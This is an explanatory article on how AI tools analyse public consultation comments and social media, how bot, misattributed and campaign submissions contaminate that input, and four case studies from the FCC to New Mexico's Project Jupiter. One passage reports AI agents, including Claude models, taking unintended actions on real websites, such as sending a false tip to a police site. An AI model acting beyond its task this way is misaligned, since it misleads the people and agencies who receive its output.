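# AI Advice Built on Online Opinion Data That May Be Fake

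## The systems that read public opinion, and what can be wrong with their input

In late 2023, the UK's Department of Health and Social Care received 118,756 responses to a public consultation on smoking and youth vaping. It attributed 90,835 of them to bots and analysed the other 27,921, according to the government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024).

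Governments have long asked the public for written views on their plans, and firms want to know what customers think of them. Both now use software to process some of these opinions, and increasingly that software is a large language model, an AI system that can sort, label and summarise text. Some of the text does not come from the people it seems to come from. Software may have sent it, or someone may have submitted it under a stranger's name, and the system usually cannot detect how much of its input is fake.

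Three kinds of system analyze public opinion. Consultation analysis covers responses to a formal invitation, such as a government consultation or a proposed regulation, and the advice goes to an official. Social listening is the automated monitoring of online posts to measure what people say about a brand, person or policy. Its usual customer is a firm, for instance one deciding whether to withdraw an advertisement. Nowcasting means estimating a present quantity, such as consumer confidence, from quickly available data before the official figures appear. An economist may read the estimate, but a trading program may also receive it as a number and act on it without human review. The recipient matters because an official who doubts the advice can go back and read the comments, which a program that receives only a number can't do.

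### Who uses these tools now

The best-documented uses of these systems are in US rulemaking. A federal agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and must respond to the significant ones before it makes the rule final. Few proposals draw more than 100,000 comments, but even a few thousand is a lot to read. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that contractors used to photocopy the comments, clip them out and sort them into categories. He thinks language software now does the same job quickly and rather effectively.

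*AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, a Bloomberg report (Lee, 2026), says the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. It also says the Department of Transportation uses "agentic" AI, meaning a model that carries out a series of steps without a new instruction for each, to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. The agencies' own documents support each claim only in part.

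The CDC's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), listed the tool in a 2024 inventory of AI uses, in an entry titled *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments* that gives some of its history. CDC staff began the work in July 2023, the month the agency published an amendment to its foreign quarantine regulation. They grouped the comments by topic and scored their sentiment, then added a generative model to capture stance, which can differ from sentiment because an angry comment may support a rule and complain only that it came too late. The staff preferred a general model because a classifier trained on comments about one rule may fail on the next, where the arguments are different. HHS put the tool at the stage of "Implementation and Assessment", gave no implementation date, and recorded the documentation of its training and evaluation data as missing or unavailable.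 The inventory therefore shows that CDC built a stance classifier and was assessing it in 2024. The evidence for its use in August 2026 is Lee's report.

CDC also has a more limited tool, described in HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling*, that only groups similar comments. Staff still review every comment by hand, which the entry describes as a legal requirement. Another HHS agency, the Administration for Children and Families, used a language model to tag comments by topic, sentiment and intent and to draft summaries, according to HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*. HHS lists that tool as retired.

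Lee's description of the US Department of Transportation's system matches the department's own document less closely. The department's *AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, part of its AI strategy for 2026 and 2027, includes an "Enterprise AI Public Comment Processing Analyzer" that would categorise and synthesise large volumes of feedback for staff to review. The department does not call the analyser agentic or mention sentiment there. Lee attributes both details to the department's "AI use plans", but they are best treated as Lee's description.

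CDC's two entries and the transportation strategy don't mention any check on who sent the comments, though staff may well do one elsewhere. But HHS answered "no" on its form to the question of whether the stance tool involves personal information that the agency maintains, which suggests that the model uses the text of a comment and no information about its sender.

### Where fake input enters, and where it disappears

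Whatever the product, the work runs through roughly the same six stages: collection, cleaning, classification, aggregation, summary and recommendation.

Fake input enters at collection, when the system takes in responses from a web form, an inbox or a feed of posts. It doesn't have to contain an opinion. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the US government's comment site, could state how many people the comment represented, and the site added that number to its public count. Marcum and Haddad tried this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, and the count went from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). Reporters had also cited 500,000 comments on a White House proposal about federal grants, when the true figure was a little over 164,000. The General Services Administration,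 which runs the site, removed the question on September 4.

During cleaning, staff or scripts fix formats and drop blank or repeated entries. This is also the natural stage to catch fakes, because each submission still has its technical traces attached: the time it arrived, the internet address it came from, and the path its sender took through the form. The UK health department used traces like these to find its bots. Many systems only tidy the data at this stage. For example, a May 2025 record of *Consult*, a tool from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that was then still in development, lists putting the data into the right format as the only pre-processing.

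Cleaning the data can also remove real people's comments. A script that deletes duplicates will delete comments from everyone who signed the same letter. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, speaking on the panel that Government Executive covered, warned that officials could just as easily tell an AI to ignore any comment that mentions race or gender. He gave no case of this in a rulemaking, but it would make the dataset as misleading as one full of bots.

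In the classification step, a model labels each text, for example as "opposes" or "worried about cost". A more accurate model would not correct for fake comments, because "opposes" is the right label for any comment that opposes the rule, even one written by a bot.

Aggregation turns labels into totals, in which fake comments can't be told apart from real ones. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments, of which 6,000 oppose its rule and 4,000 support it, and reports 60% opposition. If software sent 3,000 of the opposing comments, then only 3,000 of the remaining 7,000, or about 43%, oppose the rule, and the majority support it. The reported figure is 60% either way, so an official can't use it to detect the fakes. Someone has to go back to the individual comments, which is possible only if the agency kept them together with their technical traces.

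A model then writes a summary, such as "most respondents opposed the rule, and many cited cost." Ascher (2026) points out in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that an agency may be unable to check a model's summary of a large comment record without redoing the whole review, and suggests testing the model on past rulemakings or on a sample of comments that staff already consider significant. Those tests would show whether the summary is faithful to the comments, but not whether the comments express the views of real people.

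The last step is a recommendation, such as to withdraw the rule, pull the advertisement or sell the shares. By then the recipient has one sentence or one number, based on a count that nobody has questioned since the data was cleaned.

### Five kinds of submission

People use "fake comment" for several different things, some of which are not fake. These terms keep them apart:

- An authentic submission is one that a real person or organisation knowingly sent in its own name, whoever or whatever drafted the words. A vape shop that answers a consultation on vaping has made one, however obvious its interest.
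- A synthetic submission comes from software, with no real person behind the opinion it states. The UK department took its 90,835 bot responses to be of this kind.
- A misattributed submission carries the name of a real person who did not know of it or agree to it. A hotel owner might search a regulator's website and find a comment with her name and address on it that she has never seen.
- An AI-assisted submission is an authentic one whose text someone drafted or edited with AI, as when a retired engineer asks a chatbot to shorten four pages of notes.
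- A mass campaign is a large number of submissions that one group organises, often from a template. Campaigns sent comments at a very high rate to the US Census Bureau in 2026 over its proposal on who counts as a resident. Every submission in a campaign may be authentic.

Some of the categories overlap. A bot that signs its comments with stolen names produces submissions that are both synthetic and misattributed. The categories also leave out some inauthentic submissions. If a person types fifty replies under fifty invented names, the replies fit no category, because a human holds the opinion and no real person's name is misused. They still belong in the contaminated share, which is the fraction of a dataset that is not authentic. Analysts hardly ever know this fraction.

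Much of the confusion comes from running two questions together, namely whether AI wrote the words and whether a real person stands behind them. All four combinations occur:

| | A human wrote the text | AI wrote or edited the text |
|---|---|---|
| A real person or organisation knowingly sent it in its own name | Authentic: a nurse types her own reply, or signs a campaign's letter | Authentic and AI-assisted: the nurse has a chatbot turn her notes into paragraphs |
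| Nobody knowingly sent it in their own name | Synthetic, misattributed or both: a script posts one hand-written paragraph 5,000 times over a list of names | Synthetic, misattributed or both: a model writes 5,000 different paragraphs for the same list |

Software that detects AI writing can at best tell an analyst whether a person or an AI wrote a comment, but the analyst needs to know whether the comment expresses a real person's opinion. Such a detector would wrongly flag a nurse who used a chatbot to write up her own opinion, and it would miss a script that posts a paragraph written by a human.

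In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry mostly judges comments by whether they reflect a real person's views, rather than by whether AI wrote them. Public Citizen does not want to stop anyone from using AI to write or edit a comment, and it supports mass campaigns that don't use AI, but it objects to bots that submit comments reflecting no real person's views. Yet the memo describes more than 20,000 comments against a Southern California rule on gas appliances as "AI-generated". That term describes how the comments were written but leaves open whether residents had agreed to send them, which the air-quality authority most needed to know.

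Synthetic input need not be an attack. Marcum and Haddad's extra million was a test by two people who wanted the loophole closed. AI agents, which can now browse the web and fill in forms by themselves, can also produce synthetic input without anyone intending it. In "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use", Anthropic (October 2026) reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In one case a model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The site's handlers marked it as spam, according to Fortune (October 2026), in "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...". An agent could fill in a comment form just as easily. A stray comment would arrive without a burst of duplicates, and nobody would stand to gain from it, so an investigator looking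 for a campaign or a motive would miss it. One such comment hardly changes a total, but with so many agents at work on the web, they could add up.

### Authenticity, representativeness and substance

Even if an agency could remove every inauthentic submission, it still would not know what the public thinks, and it might not have learned anything useful about its rule. Authenticity, representativeness and substance can each occur without the other two. Authenticity depends on who sent a submission. Representativeness is how closely the respondents resemble the population whose opinion the agency wants to know, so it applies to a whole set of responses rather than any single one. Substance is whether a comment contains a usable fact or argument.

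If two thousand members of a motorists' club each send "I oppose this rule" under their own names, the comments are authentic. But they contain nothing an official could use to improve the rule, and they don't show what people outside the club think.

Input that is only representative takes a more contrived example. Someone draws 2,000 names at random from the electoral register and, without those people's knowledge, files a bare "agree" or "disagree" for each, in the proportions of the latest opinion poll. The split of opinion matches the country's, as do the ages and regions of the people named, and a table comparing respondents with census figures would look excellent. A good demographic match is therefore no evidence that the people named actually responded.

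A comment can have substance even if it represents no one's opinion. For example, an AI agent acting on no one's behalf might file a comment under an invented name, pointing out that the agency's cost estimate counts the same expense twice. Nobody holds this view, but an economist at the agency can confirm the error in ten minutes.

As Marcum and Paine (2026) explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make rules, does not require them to consider how many comments they receive. What matters is the content of the distinct arguments. Both have had to answer public comments as federal officials, and they warn that a high total can hide the few comments that contain information. Overlooking content is also a legal risk, since a court can strike down a rule if the agency failed to respond to a significant comment, and Ascher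 notes that there may be thousands of those. Duplicate comments add nothing to a list of distinct arguments, so contamination distorts the list much less than it distorts a percentage. A flood of comments can still bury good arguments, however, and an invented fact takes time to check.

Marcum and Paine also allow that a large count can serve as a social barometer of support or opposition. That is harder to accept, because a comment period doesn't guarantee that respondents are real or that they resemble the public. In the UK consultation, the age mix of individual respondents differed from the population's even after the department removed bots. People aged 35 to 54 made up about 48% of these respondents and about 26% of the population, while those aged 75 or over made up 2.4% of respondents and 8.7% of the population.

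## What happened in contaminated comment periods

The UK health department found the bots in its comment period itself and removed them before publishing any results. In three American cases, much of the evidence came from people who learned that their names were on comments they had not written. They concerned a 2017 Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposal on internet rules, a 2025 vote on gas appliances in Southern California, and a 2026 application for an air quality permit in New Mexico.

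### Net neutrality at the FCC, 2017

In 2017 the FCC, the US communications regulator, asked for comments on a plan to repeal its net neutrality rules. The rules barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery to consumers. The industry had already sued to stop the rules and lost (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

More than 22 million comments arrived, a record. The Pew Research Center studied the 21.7 million that came in by the end of August 2017 and found that only about 6% were unique. The seven most common texts made up 38% of the total, and six of them argued against the rules. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second. These patterns don't prove fraud, because authentic mass campaigns also produce copies, and a group that collects signatures for weeks may upload them all at once.

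Exact comparison also misses copies with small changes. In November 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out, the data scientist Jeff Kao published an analysis that grouped the comments by similarity. He found about 1.3 million in favour of repeal that someone had apparently assembled from one template, swapping in synonyms so that each looked different. After he removed the copies and near-copies, fewer than 800,000 comments remained. He read a random sample of 1,000 of these and found three that clearly supported repeal. Ryan Singel of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society likewise reported in 2018 that 99.7% of the unique comments opposed repeal.

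That figure probably describes the people who wrote their own comments fairly well. It is a poor guide to what Americans in general thought, since people who are angry about a proposal are more likely to comment. Both analysts also worked only from the text of the comments and didn't ask the supposed senders whether they had sent them.

New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, tried to find out who had submitted fake comments to the FCC. He investigated for six months and sent the FCC several requests that went unanswered, then opened a website in November 2017 where people could search the comments for their own names and report misuse, according to Pullen (2017) in Fortune. Pullen also wrote that more than half of "21.7 million public comments supporting the rule change" were probably fake, but 21.7 million was the total for both sides. The attorney general's office, then led by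 Letitia James, published its full findings in May 2021. They echoed BuzzFeed News' own 2019 investigation, according to its article *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*.

James's office concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, and that they came from both sides. About 8.5 million supported repeal and came from a campaign that the broadband industry funded for $4.2 million, or roughly 50 cents a comment. The campaign relied on lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. Six of these companies fabricated responses under real people's names, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), which makes those comments misattributed in the terms used here.

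According to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*, the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and said that they had not broken the law but had ignored red flags. Three lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits. The sponsors had paid for real signatures and received invented ones, so a campaign's sponsor may not know how much of its support is fake.

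The other 9.3 million or so fake comments supported net neutrality. One college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The student used software and made-up identities, so these comments were synthetic. Schneiderman's website was a poor tool for finding them because it relied on real people searching for their own names and complaining. The attorney general's office could not determine who sent the remaining 1.6 million.

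The FCC voted three to two for repeal in December 2017. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) points out that the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, had embraced repeal. The industry's fake comments therefore urged him to do something he already wanted to do. The student's fake comments did not stop him, and neither did the objections that hundreds of thousands of people wrote themselves. The fakes had no obvious effect on the outcome, but they made the comment totals useless as evidence of public opinion. The public learned the extent of the fakery more than three years after the vote.

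### The UK smoking and vaping consultation, 2023

The UK consultation ran from 12 October to 6 December 2023. It asked whether shops should ever be allowed to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, and what the government should do about vape flavours, packaging, shop displays and disposable vapes. The form had 71 questions, according to *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of how the tobacco and nicotine industries argued against the policy.

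For almost three years, the main public account of the 90,835 bot responses was a short passage in the UK government's report. Then in October 2026, Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published a study in the journal *Tobacco Control*, using that report and data they obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, describes it in detail.

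The flagged responses were very similar. None contained free text, and 90,833 of the 90,835 answered only three questions. More than 99.9% of those disagreed with restrictions on disposable vapes, and nearly all named social media as where the respondent had heard of the consultation. Maani and Gilmore calculated that if the department had counted every response as genuine, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions on disposables. With the flagged responses excluded, 79.6% supported them.

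Whoever sent the bots left the other vaping questions alone, including one on restricting vape flavours, where 51% of the remaining respondents disagreed with restrictions and 47% agreed. A much smaller number of fake responses could have produced a convincing majority there. The sender needed a very large number to reverse the result on disposables, which made the fake responses easier to notice.

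#### How the department recognised them

The department treated a response as fraudulent if its data did not fit the path that a person filling in the form by hand would follow. It said such responses were often duplicates, sent at high frequency from a small number of IP addresses.

An answer on one page of an online form can determine which page comes next, so someone clicking through the form can produce only certain combinations of answers. A program can bypass the pages and send data straight to the server, which may leave a combination that no one could have produced by hand. The department has not disclosed which combination revealed these bots.

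Some of the other patterns would be weak evidence by themselves. Duplicates are unavoidable on a tick-box form, since any two people who answer the same three questions the same way send identical responses. A real person might also answer only three questions, because respondents could skip questions and a shopkeeper who sells disposable vapes might care about nothing else. Many people in an office or a university may share one internet address. Speed is better evidence, though the department gave no figures for it. The path through the form is probably the best evidence, because it concerns how the data reached the server rather than the opinion in it. Together, these patterns are strong evidence that software sent the responses.

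#### What outsiders could not check

Maani and Gilmore could not verify the department's classification. They first asked for all the responses, but the department refused because of the cost. They then asked for only the responses it had clearly identified as bots. It refused again, saying the metadata and demographic data fell under sections 24 and 31 of the Act, which cover national security and law enforcement. After they limited the request to the content of the responses, the department released a summary table and a data file. These include the content of the flagged responses but not the technical data that would show whether they were flagged correctly.

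The department has a reasonable motive for keeping its method secret, since publishing it would help the next sender avoid detection. But the secrecy means no one else can check the 90,835 figure. Even ordinary responses were hard to obtain. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)* relied on a journalist's request for the submissions of just 13 named organisations, a number kept small so that the department would not refuse on cost.

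Some of the 27,921 responses the department kept may also be fake. Its report says that it "unambiguously identified" the bots, which suggests a high threshold that would let doubtful cases through. A department spokesperson told the Guardian that its controls "worked effectively in this case", and Maani replied in the same newspaper that "what we can't catch, we don't know about". The controls clearly worked against a crude attack.

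Nobody has publicly identified the sender. Maani and Gilmore write that they cannot determine the source, intent or commercial sponsorship of the responses from the information they have. But they think the scale and consistency suggest a coordinated campaign, and that this fits the tobacco industry's earlier attempts to manipulate consultations. Their example is the UK's consultation on plain cigarette packaging, in which 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because 90,000 forms that software filled in differ from 600,000 signatures.

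The government's figures also give a small reason to doubt that tobacco firms were responsible. Everyone who responded had to declare any links to the tobacco industry. 307 respondents did, and 64% of those who answered the question on disposables favoured restrictions. However, a few hundred people can't represent the industry, and someone running bots would be unlikely to declare an interest. The form did not ask about links to the vaping industry, which had a more direct stake in the outcome.

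#### Whether AI was involved

The press mostly attributed the responses to AI. Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, wrote that "artificial intelligence bots" had created them, and the Guardian reported that the episode is thought to be the first coordinated attempt to use AI to derail UK health policymaking. The study refers to bots and automated responses, but does not identify the technology behind them. The University of Bath's press release, *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), also uses only the term "bots".

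The responses contained no written answers, so producing them didn't require a language model. A short script that ticked the same boxes 90,000 times would have been enough. Someone may have used AI to write that script, but there is no evidence of it. The department caught a simple program, so the case is little guide to whether it would catch an AI agent that filled in all 71 questions at a human pace and gave different reasons each time.

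#### What the government did

After the department excluded the bots, 69% of those who answered wanted restrictions on disposable vapes to be an outright ban. The UK, Scottish and Welsh governments then announced a ban, which took effect in June 2025. Bot Mutiny, following the Guardian, treats the ban as part of the Tobacco and Vapes Act, which became law in April 2026, but this appears to be a mistake. The government had announced separate legislation for disposables, and *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)* lists them among the things the original bill left out.

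The government might have gone ahead with the ban even if the fake responses had not been detected. On the flavour question, a small majority of genuine respondents opposed restrictions, and the government still announced that it would seek powers to impose them. Ministers were evidently willing to go against the count when they had other reasons for a policy, though they would have had a much harder time defending the ban against a fake 81.3%.

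### Gas appliances in Southern California, 2025

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution in Los Angeles and much of the surrounding region. In 2025 its board considered a rule on gas appliances. More than 20,000 emails against the rule arrived through CiviClick, a commercial platform that organisations use to run letter-writing campaigns, and the board rejected the rule seven to five.

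The district found evidence of a problem when it contacted about 175 of the senders. Five replied, and three said they had not written the messages sent in their names. CiviClick denied sending messages without people's consent.

Three denials are enough to justify an investigation, but not to show whether the campaign was mostly fake, because 170 people didn't answer and the five who did may be unusual. Someone who finds a stranger's opinion under her own name has a reason to reply, while someone who did send the email may ignore the message, which would exaggerate the problem. But if the sender used invented or abandoned email addresses, nobody would reply, which would hide the problem. Some denials may also be honest mistakes, because a resident who clicked a button on a petition site may not recognise the letter it generated when asked about it months later.

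Public Citizen maintains that AI drafted the emails, but who drafted them doesn't establish whether each person agreed to send one. The district had no record of that agreement, though CiviClick or its client might have been able to supply it.

The effect on the vote is just as uncertain. The vote was seven to five, so even a slight influence could have mattered, since one board member changing sides would have produced a tie. But board members also hear from industry, local governments and their own staff, and some may have opposed the rule from the start. Suspect comments most plausibly changed the outcome in this case out of the four, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

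### Project Jupiter in New Mexico, 2026

Project Jupiter is a $165 billion data centre development being built for Oracle and OpenAI in Doña Ana County, southern New Mexico. One of its developers, Yucca Growth Infrastructure, wants to power it from a microgrid, a local power supply not connected to the main grid. In April 2026 the company dropped its plans for natural gas plants and applied instead for a permit to use fuel cells, which would also run on gas. The New Mexico Environment Department took public comments on the air quality permit until 6 July.

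The first complaints emerged while the comment period was still open. Three residents of Las Cruces, Albuquerque and Rio Rancho told the news outlet Source NM that canvassers in Project Jupiter T-shirts had approached them as they pumped gas or left a grocery store. All three said they had told the canvassers they were sceptical of the project or opposed it. The canvassers then asked for their email addresses to send more information. Soon afterwards, according to the report carried by News From The States, the residents received emails thanking them for comments that urged the state to approve the permit.

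Several elected officials then had similar experiences, though two of them said they had never spoken to a canvasser. Bowling (2026) reported in *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center* that state representative Cristina Parajón and a legislative aide received thank-you emails over the Independence Day weekend for comments neither had made. The sender had used an official legislative email address. Darien Fernandez, a Taos town councillor who also runs a land conservation trust, found a similar email in his personal inbox. The address on the comment was his, but the phone number, which had a Washington, D.C., area code, was not. Albuquerque city councillor Tammy Fiebelkorn announced that a comment in her name supported a project she opposes.

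This came to light because the comment system automatically sends a confirmation to the email address on each submission. This inexpensive check was effective, but only because the sender used the real email addresses of the people named. If the sender had paired real names with invented addresses, those people would not have received the confirmations and would have learned of the comments only by searching for their own names. The check also fails when people never open the message or mistake it for spam.

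#### What the attorney general found

News From The States reported that Attorney General Raúl Torrez opened an investigation on 9 July. On 14 October he sent the Environment Department a letter with the results so far, based on all 17,419 comments. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*, describes three groups that stood out.

Between 10,000 and 10,600 comments, about 60% of the total, contained the same form letter in support of the project. They came from about 9,000 internet addresses, most of which sent only one comment. Most of these comments listed out-of-state phone numbers. Many also matched a list of supporters associated with the project's campaign website, which has a page for sending the letter to the department.

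About 4,700 more comments, most of them against the permit, came from 17 internet addresses. A single computer was the source of 22 comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations. Several of the officials told Torrez's office that they had not written or authorised the comments.

The 22 comments are the clearest evidence of misuse, since both a technical trace and the denials of the people named support that conclusion. The two large groups are much harder to interpret. Thousands of identical letters from thousands of different addresses could come from an ordinary mass campaign, with supporters each clicking a button at home, or from a sender routing automated comments through many connections to make them look independent. The match with the supporter list doesn't show which happened, because the list might include people who chose to back the project or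 people like the three residents, who gave canvassers an email address and said they were against it. The phone numbers deserve a closer look, but many people keep a number from a state they used to live in, and outsiders can have views on a data centre too.

The 4,700 opposing comments came from seventeen addresses, which closely resembles the UK pattern of many responses from few addresses. But an advocacy group that collects comments on its own website and forwards them to the state could produce the same pattern, even if a willing resident had submitted each one. Every message would appear to come from the group's server. A filter that deleted comments from high-volume addresses would remove most of the opposing comments and leave nearly all the supporting form letters. If the opponents were real and the supporters included people whose names someone had misused, the filter would make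 the record less accurate and tilt it towards the developer.

Torrez wrote that his letter does not establish who is responsible for any particular comment or characterise anyone's intent. He claimed that a number of the comments cannot be used to measure public opinion until someone verifies the record. He also concluded that a "substantial share" of comments was "not sent by members of the public acting on their own", but that description arguably includes authentic comments, such as those from residents who signed a campaign's letter. The letter therefore gives no estimate of the contaminated share, and news reports that treat the two large groups as fake go further than the attorney general did.

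Torrez was not neutral about the project, which is a reason to have someone else check his analysis. *New Mexico AG backs environmental groups challenging Project Jupiter* (Bowling, 2026) reported that in September he had backed two legal challenges to it before the state Supreme Court. But he also reported the suspicious pattern among opponents of the permit, which he could have left out if he had only wanted to damage the developer's case.

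#### What has happened to the permit

The Environment Department took down the comments that Parajón reported and ordered a public hearing near the site, after strong public interest and the complaints about misused names. It later said it had strengthened its comment system's security. Yucca Growth Infrastructure did not respond to Source NM's request for comment in July. In October, Torrez asked the department to treat the flagged comments as unverified and asked the developers to preserve their own records. His investigation continues and may extend to possible crimes.

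The New Mexico Supreme Court rejected two challenges to the project in September and allowed permitting to resume, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026). By the end of October the permit schedule was also in dispute. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called the timeline unrealistic, and neither the department nor the hearing officer was willing to rule on it. On 5 November, Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reported that the state and the developers had jointly asked to delay the hearing. This was the first time the developers had wanted to slow the permit, even though finished buildings at the site had no power. Nothing so far connects that request to the disputed comments.

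### The four cases compared

| Case | What exposed the problem | Direction of the fake or suspect comments | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC, 2017 | Repeated and lightly varied text; people who found their own names; a state investigation | Both sides: about 8.5 million for repeal and 9.3 million against | Probably none: the chairman already favoured repeal |
| UK health department, 2023 | Answers that did not fit the form's path; few internet addresses; high frequency | Against restrictions on disposable vapes | None apparent: the department excluded them and the ban went ahead |
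| South Coast district, 2025 | Three of the five people who replied denied writing | Against the rule | Unknown: the board rejected the rule 7 to 5 |
| Project Jupiter, 2026 | Confirmation emails to people who had not commented; patterns in internet addresses | Misused names in support; unverified groups on both sides | Complaints preceded a public hearing; permit still undecided in early November |

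## Deciding what the data may be used for

New Mexico's Environment Department doesn't know how many of the comments on Project Jupiter are genuine, but some may still be useful. If a comment points out a mistake in the developer's emissions figures, staff can check the figures. But they can't tell from the comments what share of the public wants the permit. The harm from fake input depends on how the recipient plans to use the data, so an agency or firm should decide that before collecting any.

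An agency can use the data in three main ways. It can look for arguments and facts it had missed. It can raise an alert when something deserves a closer look, such as a sudden run of complaints about one model of car. It can also measure opinion by estimating how many people hold a view. An AI summary can easily shift from one use to another. For example, staff may ask for the main arguments, and the model may add that "most respondents" made them.

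### What fake input does to each use

Fake comments do the most damage when the data is used to measure opinion. Each one shifts the percentage a little, and enough of them can reverse the result, as the bots in the UK vaping consultation would have done.

Someone looking for arguments is better protected, because a sound argument stays sound whoever sent it, while the value of some evidence depends on the sender. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments*, the law professor Nina Mendelson says it should matter to an agency that a person commenting on a disability rule uses a prosthetic leg, or that one commenting on air quality lives among several industrial sites. An official can't check such a statement by reading it more carefully. If software made up even one such statement and the agency relies on it, the agency has relied on invented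 evidence.

Officials can at least expose invented research, but doing so takes time. A language model can produce a comment in seconds that cites a study with a plausible title, named authors and a sample size, none of them real. If an official needs an hour to establish that each study does not exist, checking five hundred such comments would take one person about three months. Staff can't skip them, because any of them might raise a point the agency has to answer.

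The main risk with alerts is a false alarm, and the harm it does depends on what happens next. Mendelson describes a rulemaking on airbag switches during the Clinton administration, when many people wrote to the Department of Transportation with largely unfounded fears about airbags and asked to be allowed to turn them off. The department convened focus groups and decided that a public information campaign would be safer than letting people deactivate airbags widely. It didn't need to know what share of drivers was afraid. If bots had sent the comments, the department would have paid for some unnecessary focus groups, which would probably have shown that few drivers shared the fear. A program that sells shares as soon as complaints rise has no second source to check them against. Even where staff check each alert, repeated false alarms do harm because staff may stop checking.

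### Why a fully authentic file is not a poll

A pollster chooses whom to ask, ideally at random, but in a consultation people decide for themselves whether to respond. Those who feel strongly or belong to an organised group are more likely to do so. Collecting more responses does little to fix this if they keep coming from the same kinds of people.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave a formula for the resulting error. For the share of people who hold some view, the gap between the respondents and the whole population is

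error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that responded, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion across the population, which is 0.5 if people are evenly split. The important term, ρ, is the correlation between responding and holding the view. To calculate it, one would score every person in the population 1 or 0 for whether they responded and 1 or 0 for whether they hold the view, then correlate the two sets of scores. If supporters and opponents are equally likely to respond, ρ and the error are both zero.

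A simple random sample of n people has a typical error of about σ/√n. Setting that equal to the error above and solving for n gives the effective sample size, which is the size of the random sample that would be about as accurate:

effective sample size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

The UK health department kept 27,921 responses, and the UK has about 54 million adults, so f is about 0.000517. With a correlation of 0.005, the effective sample size is 0.000517 divided by 0.000025, or about 21. The department would have learned roughly as much about what adults think by asking 21 of them at random. Treating the 27,921 responses as a random sample would give a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, but the actual error for an evenly split public would be about 11.

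The figure of 0.005 comes from American data, since nobody has measured the correlation for the UK consultation. Meng estimated a correlation of about that size for Trump voters in a large survey around the 2016 election. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible US voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

A correlation of 0.005 sounds negligible, but so few people responded to the UK consultation that it could not have exceeded about 0.023 even if every respondent had been on the same side. It is easier to judge as a difference in response rates. If adults were evenly split, 0.005 would mean that about 63 in every 100,000 supporters responded, compared with 40 in every 100,000 opponents. That is quite plausible for a policy that threatened some people's businesses and that health charities strongly wanted. Other values give these results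 for the same consultation:

| Correlation | Supporters' response rate relative to opponents' | Error in the reported share | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.09 times | 2 points | 517 |
| 0.002 | 1.19 times | 4 points | 129 |
| 0.005 | 1.56 times | 11 points | 21 |
| 0.01 | 2.57 times | 22 points | 5 |

Weighting the responses to match the population's age mix would help only to the extent that age explains who responds. It would not correct for a shopkeeper who replied because she sells vapes when others her age did not reply. Weighting also counts every respondent as a real member of the population. Fake responses add a separate error, and if their number is unknown, an analyst can at best calculate bounds on the true figure.

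### How large surveys got vaccination wrong

Covid-19 vaccination offered a rare chance to check this, because health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared surveys with the CDC's figures for adults who had received a first dose. One survey recruited people through Facebook and had about 250,000 responses a week. Another, from the Census Bureau, had about 75,000. By May 2021 the Facebook survey was 17 percentage points too high and the Census Bureau's was 14 points too high, while a much smaller and more traditional poll by Axios and Ipsos was far less biased. Both big surveys had invited people at random from a list of users or addresses. An open consultation has no such random selection, so there is little reason to expect it to be more accurate.

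*Big data, big problems* (2021), by the Facebook survey's designers, objects that no single number can show whether a survey is suitable for every purpose. Meng's correlation leaves out errors unrelated to who responds, and it is a poor guide to whether a survey can track trends. For deciding which places need resources, the paper puts the survey's effective sample size at thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. The objection is fair, because a survey that is always 15 points too high can still show that vaccination is rising, or that one county is behind another.

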